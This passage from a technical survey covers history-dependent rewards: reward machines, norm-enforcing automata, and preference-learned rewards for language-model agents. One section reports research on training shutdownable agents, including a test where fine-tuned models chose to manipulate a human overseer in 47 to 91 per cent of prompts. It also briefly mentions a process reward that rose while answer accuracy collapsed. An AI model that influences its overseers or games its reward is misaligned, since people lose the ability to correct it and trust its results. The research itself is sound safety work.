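A history of states and actions contains what the agent did, but not necessarily the options it turned down. If the state contains only the hotel and the date, booking the medium room gives the same history whether the agent chose from {small, medium} or from all three rooms, so no trajectory-level reward can express the room norm. If the state also lists the free rooms, the menu becomes part of the history, and f can express both the norm and the promise.

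Learning a reward from old records requires a log of the rooms that were free, as well as the trips and the rooms booked. Without the free rooms, one can't tell whether past bookings were modest, and adding more trips of the same kind doesn't help.

The agent needs to know the menu, even if the designer already does. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so a designer who sees the list of free rooms can base the reward on it. But an agent that doesn't see the list will still book as though the menus were the same. Sen's newspaper reader needs both the current menu and the history of bans, to know which papers are on sale today and why the others are missing.

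### Rewards that make randomising optimal

Suppose the user and a colleague both want the last medium room, and the user thinks fairness requires the assistant to choose between them at random. Let x be the trajectory-level reward if the user gets the room and y the reward if the colleague does. Choosing at random with equal odds earns (x + y)/2 on average, which is never more than the larger of x and y. If x = y, choosing at random is optimal, but so is giving the user the room every time.

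The argument extends to longer episodes, provided the agent can base each choice on everything that has happened so far. A policy that randomises is then equivalent to drawing a complete plan at random and following it. Its expected reward is an average of the plans' expected rewards, so at least one plan does as well without any randomising. (The designer could make tossing a real coin an available action and reward the assistant for obeying it, but then the randomness is in the coin and the policy is still deterministic.)

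A reward can make randomising strictly better if it depends on the agent's choices across several episodes that the agent can't tell apart. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, with the aim of creating AI agents that don't resist being shut down. They propose training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent does as well as it can for any given length, but chooses at random between lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under some further conditions, it would never give anything up to make a later shutdown more likely.

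Their training reward is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of "mini-episodes" in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In the i-th mini-episode, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that the agent could collect at the chosen length. Each repetition of a length raises N and so lowers the reward. The reward also depends on the menu, because k and m depend on which trajectories were available.

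With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and two mini-episodes, an agent that collects all it can each time earns 1 in the first mini-episode, whichever length it chooses. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5, about 0.949, if it repeats that length and 0.9^−0.5, about 1.054, if it switches.

| What the agent does | Expected total |
|---|---|
| chooses the same length twice | 1.949 |
| chooses each time at random, with equal odds | 2.001 |
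| chooses one length, then the other | 2.054 |

Deliberately switching between lengths would earn the most reward, but the agent can't do this because it can't remember its earlier choices or see which mini-episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy open to such an agent gives all available lengths equal probability and collects as much as possible at each. The penalty for repetition grows over the series, and an agent that always chose the same length would earn only about a fifth of the basic reward by the 32nd mini-episode.

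An agent that randomises in this way isn't indifferent between the lengths. If it were indifferent between a short run with a coin worth 2 and a long run with a coin worth 3, raising the short run's coin to 2.5 would make it choose the short run every time. Under DReST it keeps randomising, because dividing by m makes the best result at every length worth 1. The agent's preferences within single mini-episodes therefore violate completeness, and no utility function represents them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals under which all options are comparable. DReST doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the agent still maximises expected reward over the whole series of mini-episodes.

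In the main experiment, Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits evenly between two, and usefulness, the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collects. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, against 0.20 and 0.94 for the others. Because a designer outside a toy grid may not know m, the researchers also left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, but an agent that chose one length 89 per cent of the time would score 0.5, so this result still allows a strong lean towards one length.

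These agents had learned a single grid, whereas Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. With two standard training algorithms, neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for agents trained on coins alone. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for those agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the problem. On 1,000 new prompts, it always chose the best option for one of the two lengths, the long one 436 times and the short one 564 times.

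The evidence on shutdown itself is much weaker. Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 prompts, each with two options. One option raised the expected reward by influencing a human overseer, while the other kept the oversight in place and earned more for a given trajectory length. The model trained on coins alone chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model did so 47 per cent of the time. The drop is large, but a model choosing at random would score about the same as the DReST model, whereas the theory predicts that a neutral agent would reliably keep the oversight.

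## Reward machines

One bit is enough to record a promise, but the designer has to work out which events set the bit, which clear it and what reward each booking then earns. A reward machine is a standard form for these rules, a finite-state automaton that takes in labelled events and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first published the proposal in 2018 and refined it in *Reward Machines* (2020). They argue that since someone has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent, which could use it to learn faster.

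### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine needs five things:

- a finite set of machine states, some of which may be terminal
- a start state
- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which gives the set of events that occur when action a takes the environment from state s to state s′
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events
- a reward output, which gives a number from the current machine state and the events

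Four machine states are enough to track the promise to leave the medium room free: "no promise" (the starting state), "promise open", "kept" and "broken". Suppose that all three rooms are free, a booking ends the episode and there is no discounting.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no promise | makes the promise | promise open | 1 |
| no promise | books small, medium or large | no promise | 1, 2 or 0.5 |
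| promise open | colleague releases the assistant | no promise | −1 |
| promise open | books small | kept | 1 |
| promise open | books large | kept | 0.5 |
| promise open | books medium | broken | 0 |

On any other event, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0. If the assistant makes the promise, the machine moves to "promise open" and outputs 1. If the assistant then checks the price of breakfast, the machine stays in that state and outputs 0. If the assistant next books the small room, the machine moves to "kept" and outputs another 1, for a total of 2. If the assistant books the medium room instead, the machine moves to "broken" and the total stays at 1. All four histories have the same total rewards as they did with the promise bit.

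Without the −1 for a release, an assistant that could talk its colleague into releasing it from a promise could promise and be released over and over, earning 1 each time.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this type of machine "simple" because its rewards depend only on the machine state and the events. In their general version, each machine state outputs a reward function, which can also depend on the environment state and the action. They needed the general version for a simulated robot that received a small penalty for using force.

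### The product with the environment

The machine state can be added to the environment state, as the promise bit was. Each state in the product of the environment and the machine is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. With 10 environment states and 4 machine states, the product has 40 states.

The reward is Markov in the product because u contains everything about the past that affects the reward. When the agent takes action a in the pair (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with the same probability as before. The labelling function determines the events from s, a and s′, and these events together with u determine both the reward and the next machine state u′.

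In 20 of the 40 pairs, the machine is in "kept" or "broken" and the episode is over. The agent has to learn about only the other 20, the same number as with the promise bit, so the machine doesn't make the problem smaller for a single promise. Its advantage is that a learning algorithm can look up the reward each event would have produced in every machine state.

### Learning on the product

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps an estimate q of the return from each action in each state. On the product, the estimates take the form q(s, u, a). After each step the algorithm makes the update

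q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

where r is the reward, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves. If the episode has ended, the term with the maximum is zero.

This method does not use the table of transitions, so Toro Icarte and colleagues developed one that does, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, CRM computes the reward the same step would have earned in every non-terminal machine state and learns from all the results.

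For example, suppose every estimate starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the settings they used in their grid worlds. The assistant books the medium room without having promised anything and gets a reward of 2, so the estimate for that pair stays at 2. CRM also calculates that the same booking would have earned a reward of 0 with a promise open and lowers the estimate for that case from 2 to 1, so the assistant begins to learn to avoid breaking promises without having broken one.

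CRM with a table of estimates converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof assumes that the environment behaves the same way whatever the machine state is. If a colleague who had been promised the medium room would turn down other hotels, the environment state would have to record the promise too.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each move between machine states. It often learned quickly, but it could end up with a poor overall plan because each policy is trained only to finish its own stage. When the task was to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, the method learned to go to the nearest coffee station, even if using another one made the whole trip shorter.

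In the experiments, CRM and the hierarchical method both learned from fewer steps than Q-learning or its neural-network counterparts did on the product alone. The clearest case was a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed 9 laps by the end of training. The hierarchical method completed about 6, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The baseline did no better than random after 30 million steps. A second task, a straight run past several markers to a final point, favoured the hierarchical method, which finished in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

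The extra updates take computing time. On a single task in a small office grid, training took 11.9 seconds with CRM and 2.5 seconds with ordinary Q-learning. On ten tasks in a larger, Minecraft-like grid, it took 49 minutes with CRM and 1.3 minutes with Q-learning. The extra time matters less when trials in the environment are expensive, as they would be for an assistant that books real rooms.

### What a finite number of states can't record

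A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can also express some history-conditioned rewards. The exact limit, stated by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is that the reward may distinguish between histories only by which of a finite set of regular expressions they match. A regular expression is a pattern built from single steps by putting them in sequence, offering alternatives and allowing repetition. An example is "a promise, then any number of steps without a release, then a booking of the medium room".

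A reward machine therefore cannot count without limit. Suppose the assistant makes some number of promises and should then earn a reward for keeping exactly that many. A machine with k states must end up in the same state for two different numbers of promises from 0 to k, because there are k + 1 such numbers. From then on, it gives the same rewards for the same events, although one number requires more kept promises than the other. The machine can reward every count correctly only if the environment state records the count.

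A reward machine can count up to a fixed bound by using one state for each count. For example, it can count up to five promises with six states, for counts 0 to 5. A maximum episode length bounds every count, so the practical limit is often the size of the machine.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid sees the letter A some number of times, then B, and must then see C as many times as it saw A. The machine for this task needs only one counter and two non-terminal states. With two or more counters, such a machine can carry out any computation. Counters make the machine's description shorter, but the agent needs to know the counter's value as well as the machine state, so a counter that can reach 100 still multiplies the number of states to learn about by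 roughly 100.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead, which is a list where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. A machine with one stack is more expressive than a machine with one counter but less expressive than a machine with two. A stack suits tasks in which the agent has to undo its steps in reverse order, such as finding treasure in a maze and going back by the same route. Each step toward the treasure adds a direction to the stack, and each correct step back removes one.

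The agent often doesn't need to see the whole stack. In the maze, the top item is the next direction to move. There are more than a trillion routes of 20 steps in four directions, but the top of the stack has only five possible values, counting empty. In tests on mazes measuring 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, an agent that saw only the top item learned all three. An agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest, as did an agent that used counters and ordinary Q-learning. An agent that combined counters with the counterfactual method learned none. The comparison somewhat disadvantages counters, because encoding a route in them took so many operations that episodes probably hit a time limit. On the letter task, an agent that used counters with the counterfactual method did about as well as one that saw only the top of a stack.

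Varricchione and colleagues tested whether a neural network with its own memory could replace this machinery. In their task, the agent touches eight numbered balls and then has to repeat their odd-even pattern in reverse. In the larger of two arenas, a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, never learned the task, while an agent with the stack machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode.

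### Conditions that should hold forever

Some requirements never end, such as patrolling a building indefinitely. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four corner rooms, with a dangling live wire on the path between two of them. The robot can avoid the wire by retracing its steps along a longer route. It can also try to fix the wire, which opens the shorter route, but the attempt disables the robot with probability 1/5.

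A reward for each completed round favours the risky plan. If the four sides of the circuit are equally long, a short round takes four sides and a safe one takes six, so a robot that survives the risky plan completes rounds 1.5 times as fast. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the risky plan's expected reward is 1.2 times that of the safe plan for a robot that hardly discounts the future. A less patient robot would favour the risky plan even more, so adjusting the discount factor doesn't help.

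Hahn and colleagues let the designer mark certain machine transitions as ones that should occur infinitely often. The agent first maximises the probability of this and uses the discounted reward only to break ties. A patrolling robot therefore chooses a safe plan that keeps the patrol going with probability 1 over a risky plan that does so with probability 0.8, and it did so when they trained it with a form of Q-learning. An ordinary reward machine cannot express this requirement, because no finite history can show whether a patrol will go on forever.

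### Inferring the machine from experience

An agent can also try to infer a reward machine from the events and rewards it encounters. The usual approach is to find the smallest machine consistent with the data, train a policy with it, and look for a new machine when an episode contradicts the current one.

Suppose the assistant has seen two episodes. In one, it promised and then booked the small room, receiving a reward of 1 for each step. In the other, it booked the medium room without promising and received 2. A machine with one non-terminal state fits both episodes if it gives 1 for a promise, 1 for the small room and 2 for the medium room. Under this machine, promising and then booking the medium room would give the highest total, 3, so the assistant tries it and receives 1 and then 0. A machine with one non-terminal state can't give both 2 and 0 for the medium room, so the next machine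 has two.

The assistant had to break a promise to find this out, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real colleague. Demonstrations by someone who always keeps promises wouldn't contain the episode that rules out the simpler machine. As a compromise, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest future work where a person specifies the states and transitions and the learner fills in the rewards from demonstrations.

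Noise causes a different problem. If the medium room pays 1.9 on one trip and 2.1 on the next after the same events, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. In other cases, the inferred machine grows far too large because it encodes random variation as a pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025; shorter version 2022) let the machine output a probability distribution over rewards. Their algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a known distance of the machine's mean for it. With a distance of 0.2, a mean of 2 fits both trips. Machines with the same means lead to the same optimal policies, so the algorithm doesn't have to get the rest of the distribution right. In two case studies, it outperformed existing inference methods and a simpler approach that averages out the noise.

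The method assumes that noise can't make two different rewards indistinguishable. Suppose the reward in the medium room varies from 0 to 4 when there is no promise, with a mean of 2, and is always 0 when there is one. The known distance then has to be 2, so the learner treats the 0 for a broken promise as a low draw from the same noisy reward and doesn't add a second state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that inference methods also tend to assume that the labels are correct. If the software that detects promises misses one, the machine stays in the "no promise" state and gives the assistant a reward of 2 for taking its colleague's room.

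### When a machine can encode a menu norm

Like any reward on histories, a reward machine can express the norm against taking the largest room only if its inputs include information about the menu. If the only labels are "books small", "books medium" and "books large", a simple reward machine with any number of states gives the same reward for booking the medium room after the same earlier labels, regardless of which other rooms were free.

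If the environment state lists the free rooms, the labelling function can output the label "books the largest of several", and the machine needs only one state. A machine of the general type doesn't need that label, because its reward can depend directly on the environment state.

Memory becomes useful if the assistant sees the list at one step and books at a later one. Suppose a search page shows the free rooms but the booking page doesn't. A label on the search step can report whether the large room is free and move the machine into one of two states:

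- "Large free" pays 1 for the small room, 2 for the medium room and 0.5 for the large room.
- "Large not free" pays 1 for the small room and −0.5 for the medium room.

These rewards produce all four bookings the norm requires. The label has to arrive before the booking, or the assistant can't use it. If hotels add larger rooms, as with the suite, the designer needs more labels and states.

### Norms imposed through automata

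In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used the same construction to add norms to an agent that already has a task. The agent learns its task from one set of features of the world, while an authority uses a separate set to write requirements in temporal logic. An automaton tracks each requirement, and the agent earns an extra reward for satisfying it. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to follow the requirements as far as possible while still pursuing its own goals.

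Rewarding compliance works badly for norms that apply only in certain circumstances. An assistant that has promised nothing complies with the norm of keeping promises, so it could collect rewards by making the episode last longer. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore write formulas for violations and attach penalties to them. The assistant violates the promise norm if it promises and then books the medium room before being released from the promise.

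The designer still has to choose the size of each penalty. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms. They tested this on a simulated merchant whose first duty was to reach the market by sunset and whose second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so a larger penalty doesn't mean a higher-ranked norm. The trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around another, although the route through that second area offered more goods to sell.

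Their automata also reset after a violation, so a second violation is penalized as much as the first. In the promise machine above, "broken" is terminal. That is fine for one booking, but on a longer trip an assistant that had broken one promise would face no penalty for breaking another. Because the merchant learned a separate set of estimates for each norm, the designers could switch a norm on or off without retraining. But the computation is demanding, taking about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for the two norms above.

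In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) moved to neural networks and the game Pac-Man, where the player normally earns 200 points for each ghost it eats. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of norms, so they gave the network the state of each automaton as an input instead of building a table. They searched for penalties by trial and error, with 100 trials for each set of norms. The table gives average violations per game for agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm.

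| Norm | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Don't eat ghosts | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Give up a turn after eating a ghost | 3.39 | 0.003 |

The last two norms depend on the history, and the agents learned both. The figure for giving up a turn comes from agents trained on all three norms together. The ban on eating ghosts reduced the average score from 1,498 to 839, a drop roughly equal to the value of the uneaten ghosts.

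Results were less consistent when norms conflicted. Agents trained on both the ban and the higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost early should eat exactly one ghost. The PPO agents ate 1.03 per game on average and missed the deadline in about 4 per cent of games. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, another standard algorithm, missed it in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without norms. A reward can be hard to learn from even when the automaton encodes the norm correctly.

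Neufeld and colleagues also tried a ban with an exception for blue ghosts. The deep Q-network agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without the ban, but the PPO agents ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues say this is probably because the features they gave the agents made it hard for PPO to tell blue ghosts from orange ones. The labels distinguished the two, so the penalties were correct, but an agent that can't reliably see the difference does better to leave both alone.

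## Learning history-dependent rewards from human judgements

A designer who writes a reward machine has to know in advance which events matter. People often find it easier to judge which of two finished trips the assistant handled better. An algorithm can fit a reward to many such judgements. If that reward is allowed to depend on the history, it could capture a norm such as keeping promises without anyone writing the norm down.

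### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people choose between trajectories A and B with probabilities that depend on their totals, G(A) and G(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

A has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred when the totals are equal, and a 73 per cent chance when its total is higher by 1. In the standard version, the total G is the undiscounted sum of a Markov reward over the steps. The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

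Suppose judges prefer the small room to the medium one 90 per cent of the time after a promise, and prefer medium to small 90 per cent of the time when there was no promise. If the state doesn't record the promise, the difference in reward, r(small) − r(medium), is the same in both cases, so the model has to predict the same percentage for both. With equal numbers of the two comparisons, the best fit is 50 per cent. If four comparisons in five involve no promise, medium wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of them. The fitted reward then favours medium everywhere, however many judgements are collected in the same proportions, and an assistant trained on it breaks its promises.

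The remedy is to replace R(sₜ, aₜ) with r(hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to and including step t, and to compute it with a neural network that processes sequences. The formula for the probabilities stays the same. But people have judged whole trips, and an agent usually learns more easily from a reward at each step, so the model also has to divide the credit among the steps.

### A recurrent hidden state

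*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats learning history-dependent rewards as a problem where each label belongs to a bag of items, and the learner has to work out what each item contributed. The trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. The labels are numerical totals instead of comparisons, and the model minimises the squared error in predicting them.

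The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates a hidden state z at each step:

zₜ₊₁ = δ(zₜ, sₜ, aₜ), with reward R(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ₊₁)

The hidden state does the job of the machine state in a reward machine, except that it consists of continuous numbers and the network learns the update rule δ from data. Early and colleagues compared three ways of assigning credit:

- Predict the total from the hidden state after each step, and take the increase as that step's reward. Bowling and colleagues use the same subtraction to turn a utility into rewards.
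- Output a reward at each step, and train the network on the sum.
- Do the same, but also feed the current state and action directly to the output, so that the hidden state only has to carry the memory.

They tested these on five simulated tasks. In the task most like a promise, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone, and the state contains only the agent's position. A Markov model predicted total reward with an average squared error of 7.76, against 0.36, 0.49 and 0.39 for the three designs in the order above. For single-step rewards, the subtraction method's error was 0.010, hardly better than the Markov model's 0.011, while the other two designs had errors of 0.002 and 0.001. The subtraction method was the best at predicting totals but poor at assigning credit to individual steps, probably because training never checks its intermediate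 predictions.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the hidden state as an input. Agents trained with the third design performed closest to agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks. In a lunar lander task that required landing, waiting and then taking off again to hover, only agents trained with this design reliably learned to hover.

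A program, not people, produced the labels. Early and colleagues imitated human error by swapping labels at random. On every measure but one, the third design outperformed the Markov model with clean labels until at least 30 per cent of its own labels were swapped. But human errors are unlikely to be this random.

### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, worked with real comparisons and added a weight for each step:

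G = w₁r(h₁) + w₂r(h₂) + …

The reward at a step depends on the history up to that step, while the weight depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The weights add up to 1 and are meant to reflect how striking moments influence people's judgements more than others. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produces both the rewards and the weights.

The researchers themselves compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset. They also generated labels with a script that added up each benchmark's Markov reward. The table gives average scores for agents trained on the fitted rewards. A score of 100 matches an expert in the first two groups of tasks, and the third group is scored by success rate.

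| Tasks | Labels | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Ant robot in a maze | script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Legged locomotion | human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Legged locomotion | script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

The gain in the maze is large, but it is nearly as large with scripted labels, which didn't depend on the history. So the maze scores don't show that the human judgements depended on the history. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helps the network produce a reward that is easier to learn from. Better evidence of history dependence comes from a one-legged robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in each jump. The reward has to keep track of the number of rotations,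 and an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick.

Kim and colleagues train the agent on the rewards r(hₜ) without the weights, which can reverse a judgement. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1 and 1 with weights of 0.5 each, for a weighted total of 1, and another has rewards of 3 and 0 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, for a weighted total of 0.3. The model predicts that people prefer the first clip, but an agent that adds up the unweighted rewards ranks the second higher, by 3 to 2.

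Their agents also chose actions from the current state alone. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) notes that work on history-dependent reward models still used Markov algorithms to train the agent. As with the promise bit, the agent needs to see the relevant history too. Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent the previous step's predicted reward as a small memory, but the average maze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They attribute the drop to an algorithm tuned for Markov problems.

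### Reward models for language-model agents

A language-model agent produces a record of its reasoning, its tool calls and the results the tools return. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer, a step-level or process reward scores individual steps, and a trajectory-level reward model scores the full record. In the booking assistant example, the assistant's earlier promise would appear in the full record but not in the final message, "medium room booked".

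Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, compared scores based on tool calls with scores based on the final answer. They labelled 925 trajectories by hand and had a large language model judge each one both ways. The model's judgements matched the human labels 74.59 per cent of the time on whether the tool calls were complete, and 65.30 per cent of the time on the final answers.

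Li and colleagues then trained agents on each score and tested them on 855 questions that needed tools. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the agent trained on tool calls answered 51.6 per cent correctly and the one trained on final answers 45.2 per cent. But they also changed which part of the agent they trained, leaving an untrained model to write the answers. That change alone raised accuracy from 41.4 to 44.4 per cent when they trained on examples without any reward, so the reward may explain only part of the difference.

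Process rewards have also helped data-analysis agents. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), agents trained with them scored 78.73 per cent on the DABench benchmark, ahead of agents trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after 200 steps. But *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes a run in which the process reward rose late in training while the reward for correct answers collapsed. That run scored tool calls only on whether they fitted the goal before the agent made them. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses process rewards only to rank failed attempts by how close they came to success.

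What a trajectory-level model learns depends on where its labels come from. In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) train one on pairs, each with a poor tool-use record and a language model's repaired version of it. Fixed rules determine which records are poor. A record fails if its answer is wrong, and otherwise loses points for length, repetition and words that suggest doubt, such as "maybe" or "recheck". Under these rules, an assistant would lose points for stopping to recheck whether it had promised the room.

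A score for a whole trajectory can also be an average of judgements about short parts of it. Two of the seven scores in *ASTRA* (2026) average judgements of how well the agent understood and used the tool response just before each round of calls, so they aren't designed to account for a promise made ten rounds earlier.

Benchmarks for these judges are recent. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories, each of which experts reviewed for success, side effects and repetition. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories, in which each judge sees the list of tools, the conversation and the full record. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test. The best judge that compared the trajectories side by side averaged 69.96 per cent over the test's seven parts, and the best reward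 model that scored them separately averaged 69.21 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

On pairs that tested when to refuse a request, general-purpose judges ranged from 41 to 85 per cent, while the models that scored trajectories separately stayed between 49 and 59. There were only 51 such pairs, so each figure could be off by ten points or more. A panel of language models supplied the labels. Two people checked a sample and mostly agreed with each other, but the published figures don't measure their agreement with the panel.

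### When the state is the whole text

Researchers often model text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or part of one) so far, and the action is the next token. *From r to Q\** (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both use this setup. In the latter, every token earns 0 except the one that ends the response, which earns the score for the whole text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the most recent token alone would not be a Markov state, because it contains too little of the history. *CPGD* (2025) describes the other common formulation, in which the prompt is the state and the entire response is a single action.

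Any reward on whole texts is Markov because the state contains the whole text. If the text includes a promise, the designer doesn't need to add a bit to the state to record it, and the theorems about what Markov rewards can't express no longer rule out a reward for keeping the promise.

But this describes only the reward model's inputs and leaves open how the model uses them. A model that gave the medium room 2 points whatever the assistant had promised would also be Markov, as would one that scored only the last sentence. The Markov property often makes learning easier because many histories lead to the same state, so the agent can reuse what it learned from one of them. It doesn't help in that way here, because the state is the whole text and different texts are always different states. Anything learned from one promise carries over to the next only if the network generalises.

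Wang and colleagues found that some judges failed to use information in their input. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the trajectory that carried out the original plan. Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run of helpful turns. Accuracy fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance.

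Even a judge that did well on these pairs might not track promises, because both trajectories in a pair answer the same request. A more direct test would keep the booking fixed and edit the earlier text. Adding a promise to leave the medium room free should lower the score for booking it, and adding a message in which the colleague releases the assistant from that promise should raise it again. For refusals, suppose the assistant declines to give out a colleague's room number, then gives it to the same person after they only reword the question. That transcript should score lower than one in which the colleague agreed to share the number before the assistant gave it out.

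The state also includes only what is in the text. If the assistant made its promise in last week's conversation and nobody has copied it into this one, the reward can't depend on that promise.

### What comparisons leave open

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of people's preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Comparisons of complete trips provide information about, at most, the differences between their total rewards. Suppose a promise earns 1 and booking the small room afterwards earns 1 more. Moving the first point from the promise to whichever booking follows it leaves every total the same, so the two rewards cannot be distinguished by comparing complete trips.

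An agent that maximises undiscounted totals would behave the same under both rewards, but one with a discount factor of 0.5 might not. Keeping a promise is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 under the first reward and 0.5 × 2 = 1 under the second. Declining to promise and booking the medium room for 2 points is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 under either, so only the first reward gives this agent a reason to promise.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons between fragments of trips leave little about the reward undetermined if people compare fragments as short as a single step and their errors follow the assumed formula exactly. The error rate indicates how much better one fragment is than another, since a 90 per cent preference implies a larger difference in reward than a 60 per cent one. If people always picked the better fragment, their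 choices would reveal only the order of the fragments.

The data also don't show whether people were adding up rewards or regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the same likelihood fits both kinds of judge. If they were adding up regret, the fitted function measures how far an action falls short, not its reward. With rooms worth 1, 2 and 3, booking the medium room falls short by 1 if the large room is free and by 0 if it isn't. The fitted score would then depend on the menu even though the judge simply likes larger rooms.

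Comparisons also do not distinguish a norm from a memory bias. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state in their model could describe the environment or the judge's mind, and the mathematics would be the same. People tend to give extra weight to the most intense and the most recent moments of an experience. If judges rate a trip lower when its one bad moment comes last, they may care about the order, or they may just remember the ending best. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should learn to satisfy such biases.

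Some ambiguities go away with more data. If none of the trips includes a colleague releasing the assistant from a promise, the rule "never book the medium room after promising it" fits the data as well as "never book it while the promise is in force". Comparisons that include a release would separate the two rules, but someone has to think to collect them.

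## What reward learning assumes about irrelevant alternatives

Rewards are often fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, whose standard extension to three or more options implies IIA, so adding an option never changes the odds between the others. Groups of people violate IIA in simple cases, and recent tests have found that AI models do too. Most of these violations have nothing to do with norms, but the room norm also violates IIA, so a reward fitted this way can't represent it.

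### Where the assumption enters

Luce's model of choice gives each option x a positive strength v(x). The probability of choosing x from a menu M is its share of the total strength on that menu:

P(x from M) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every y in M)

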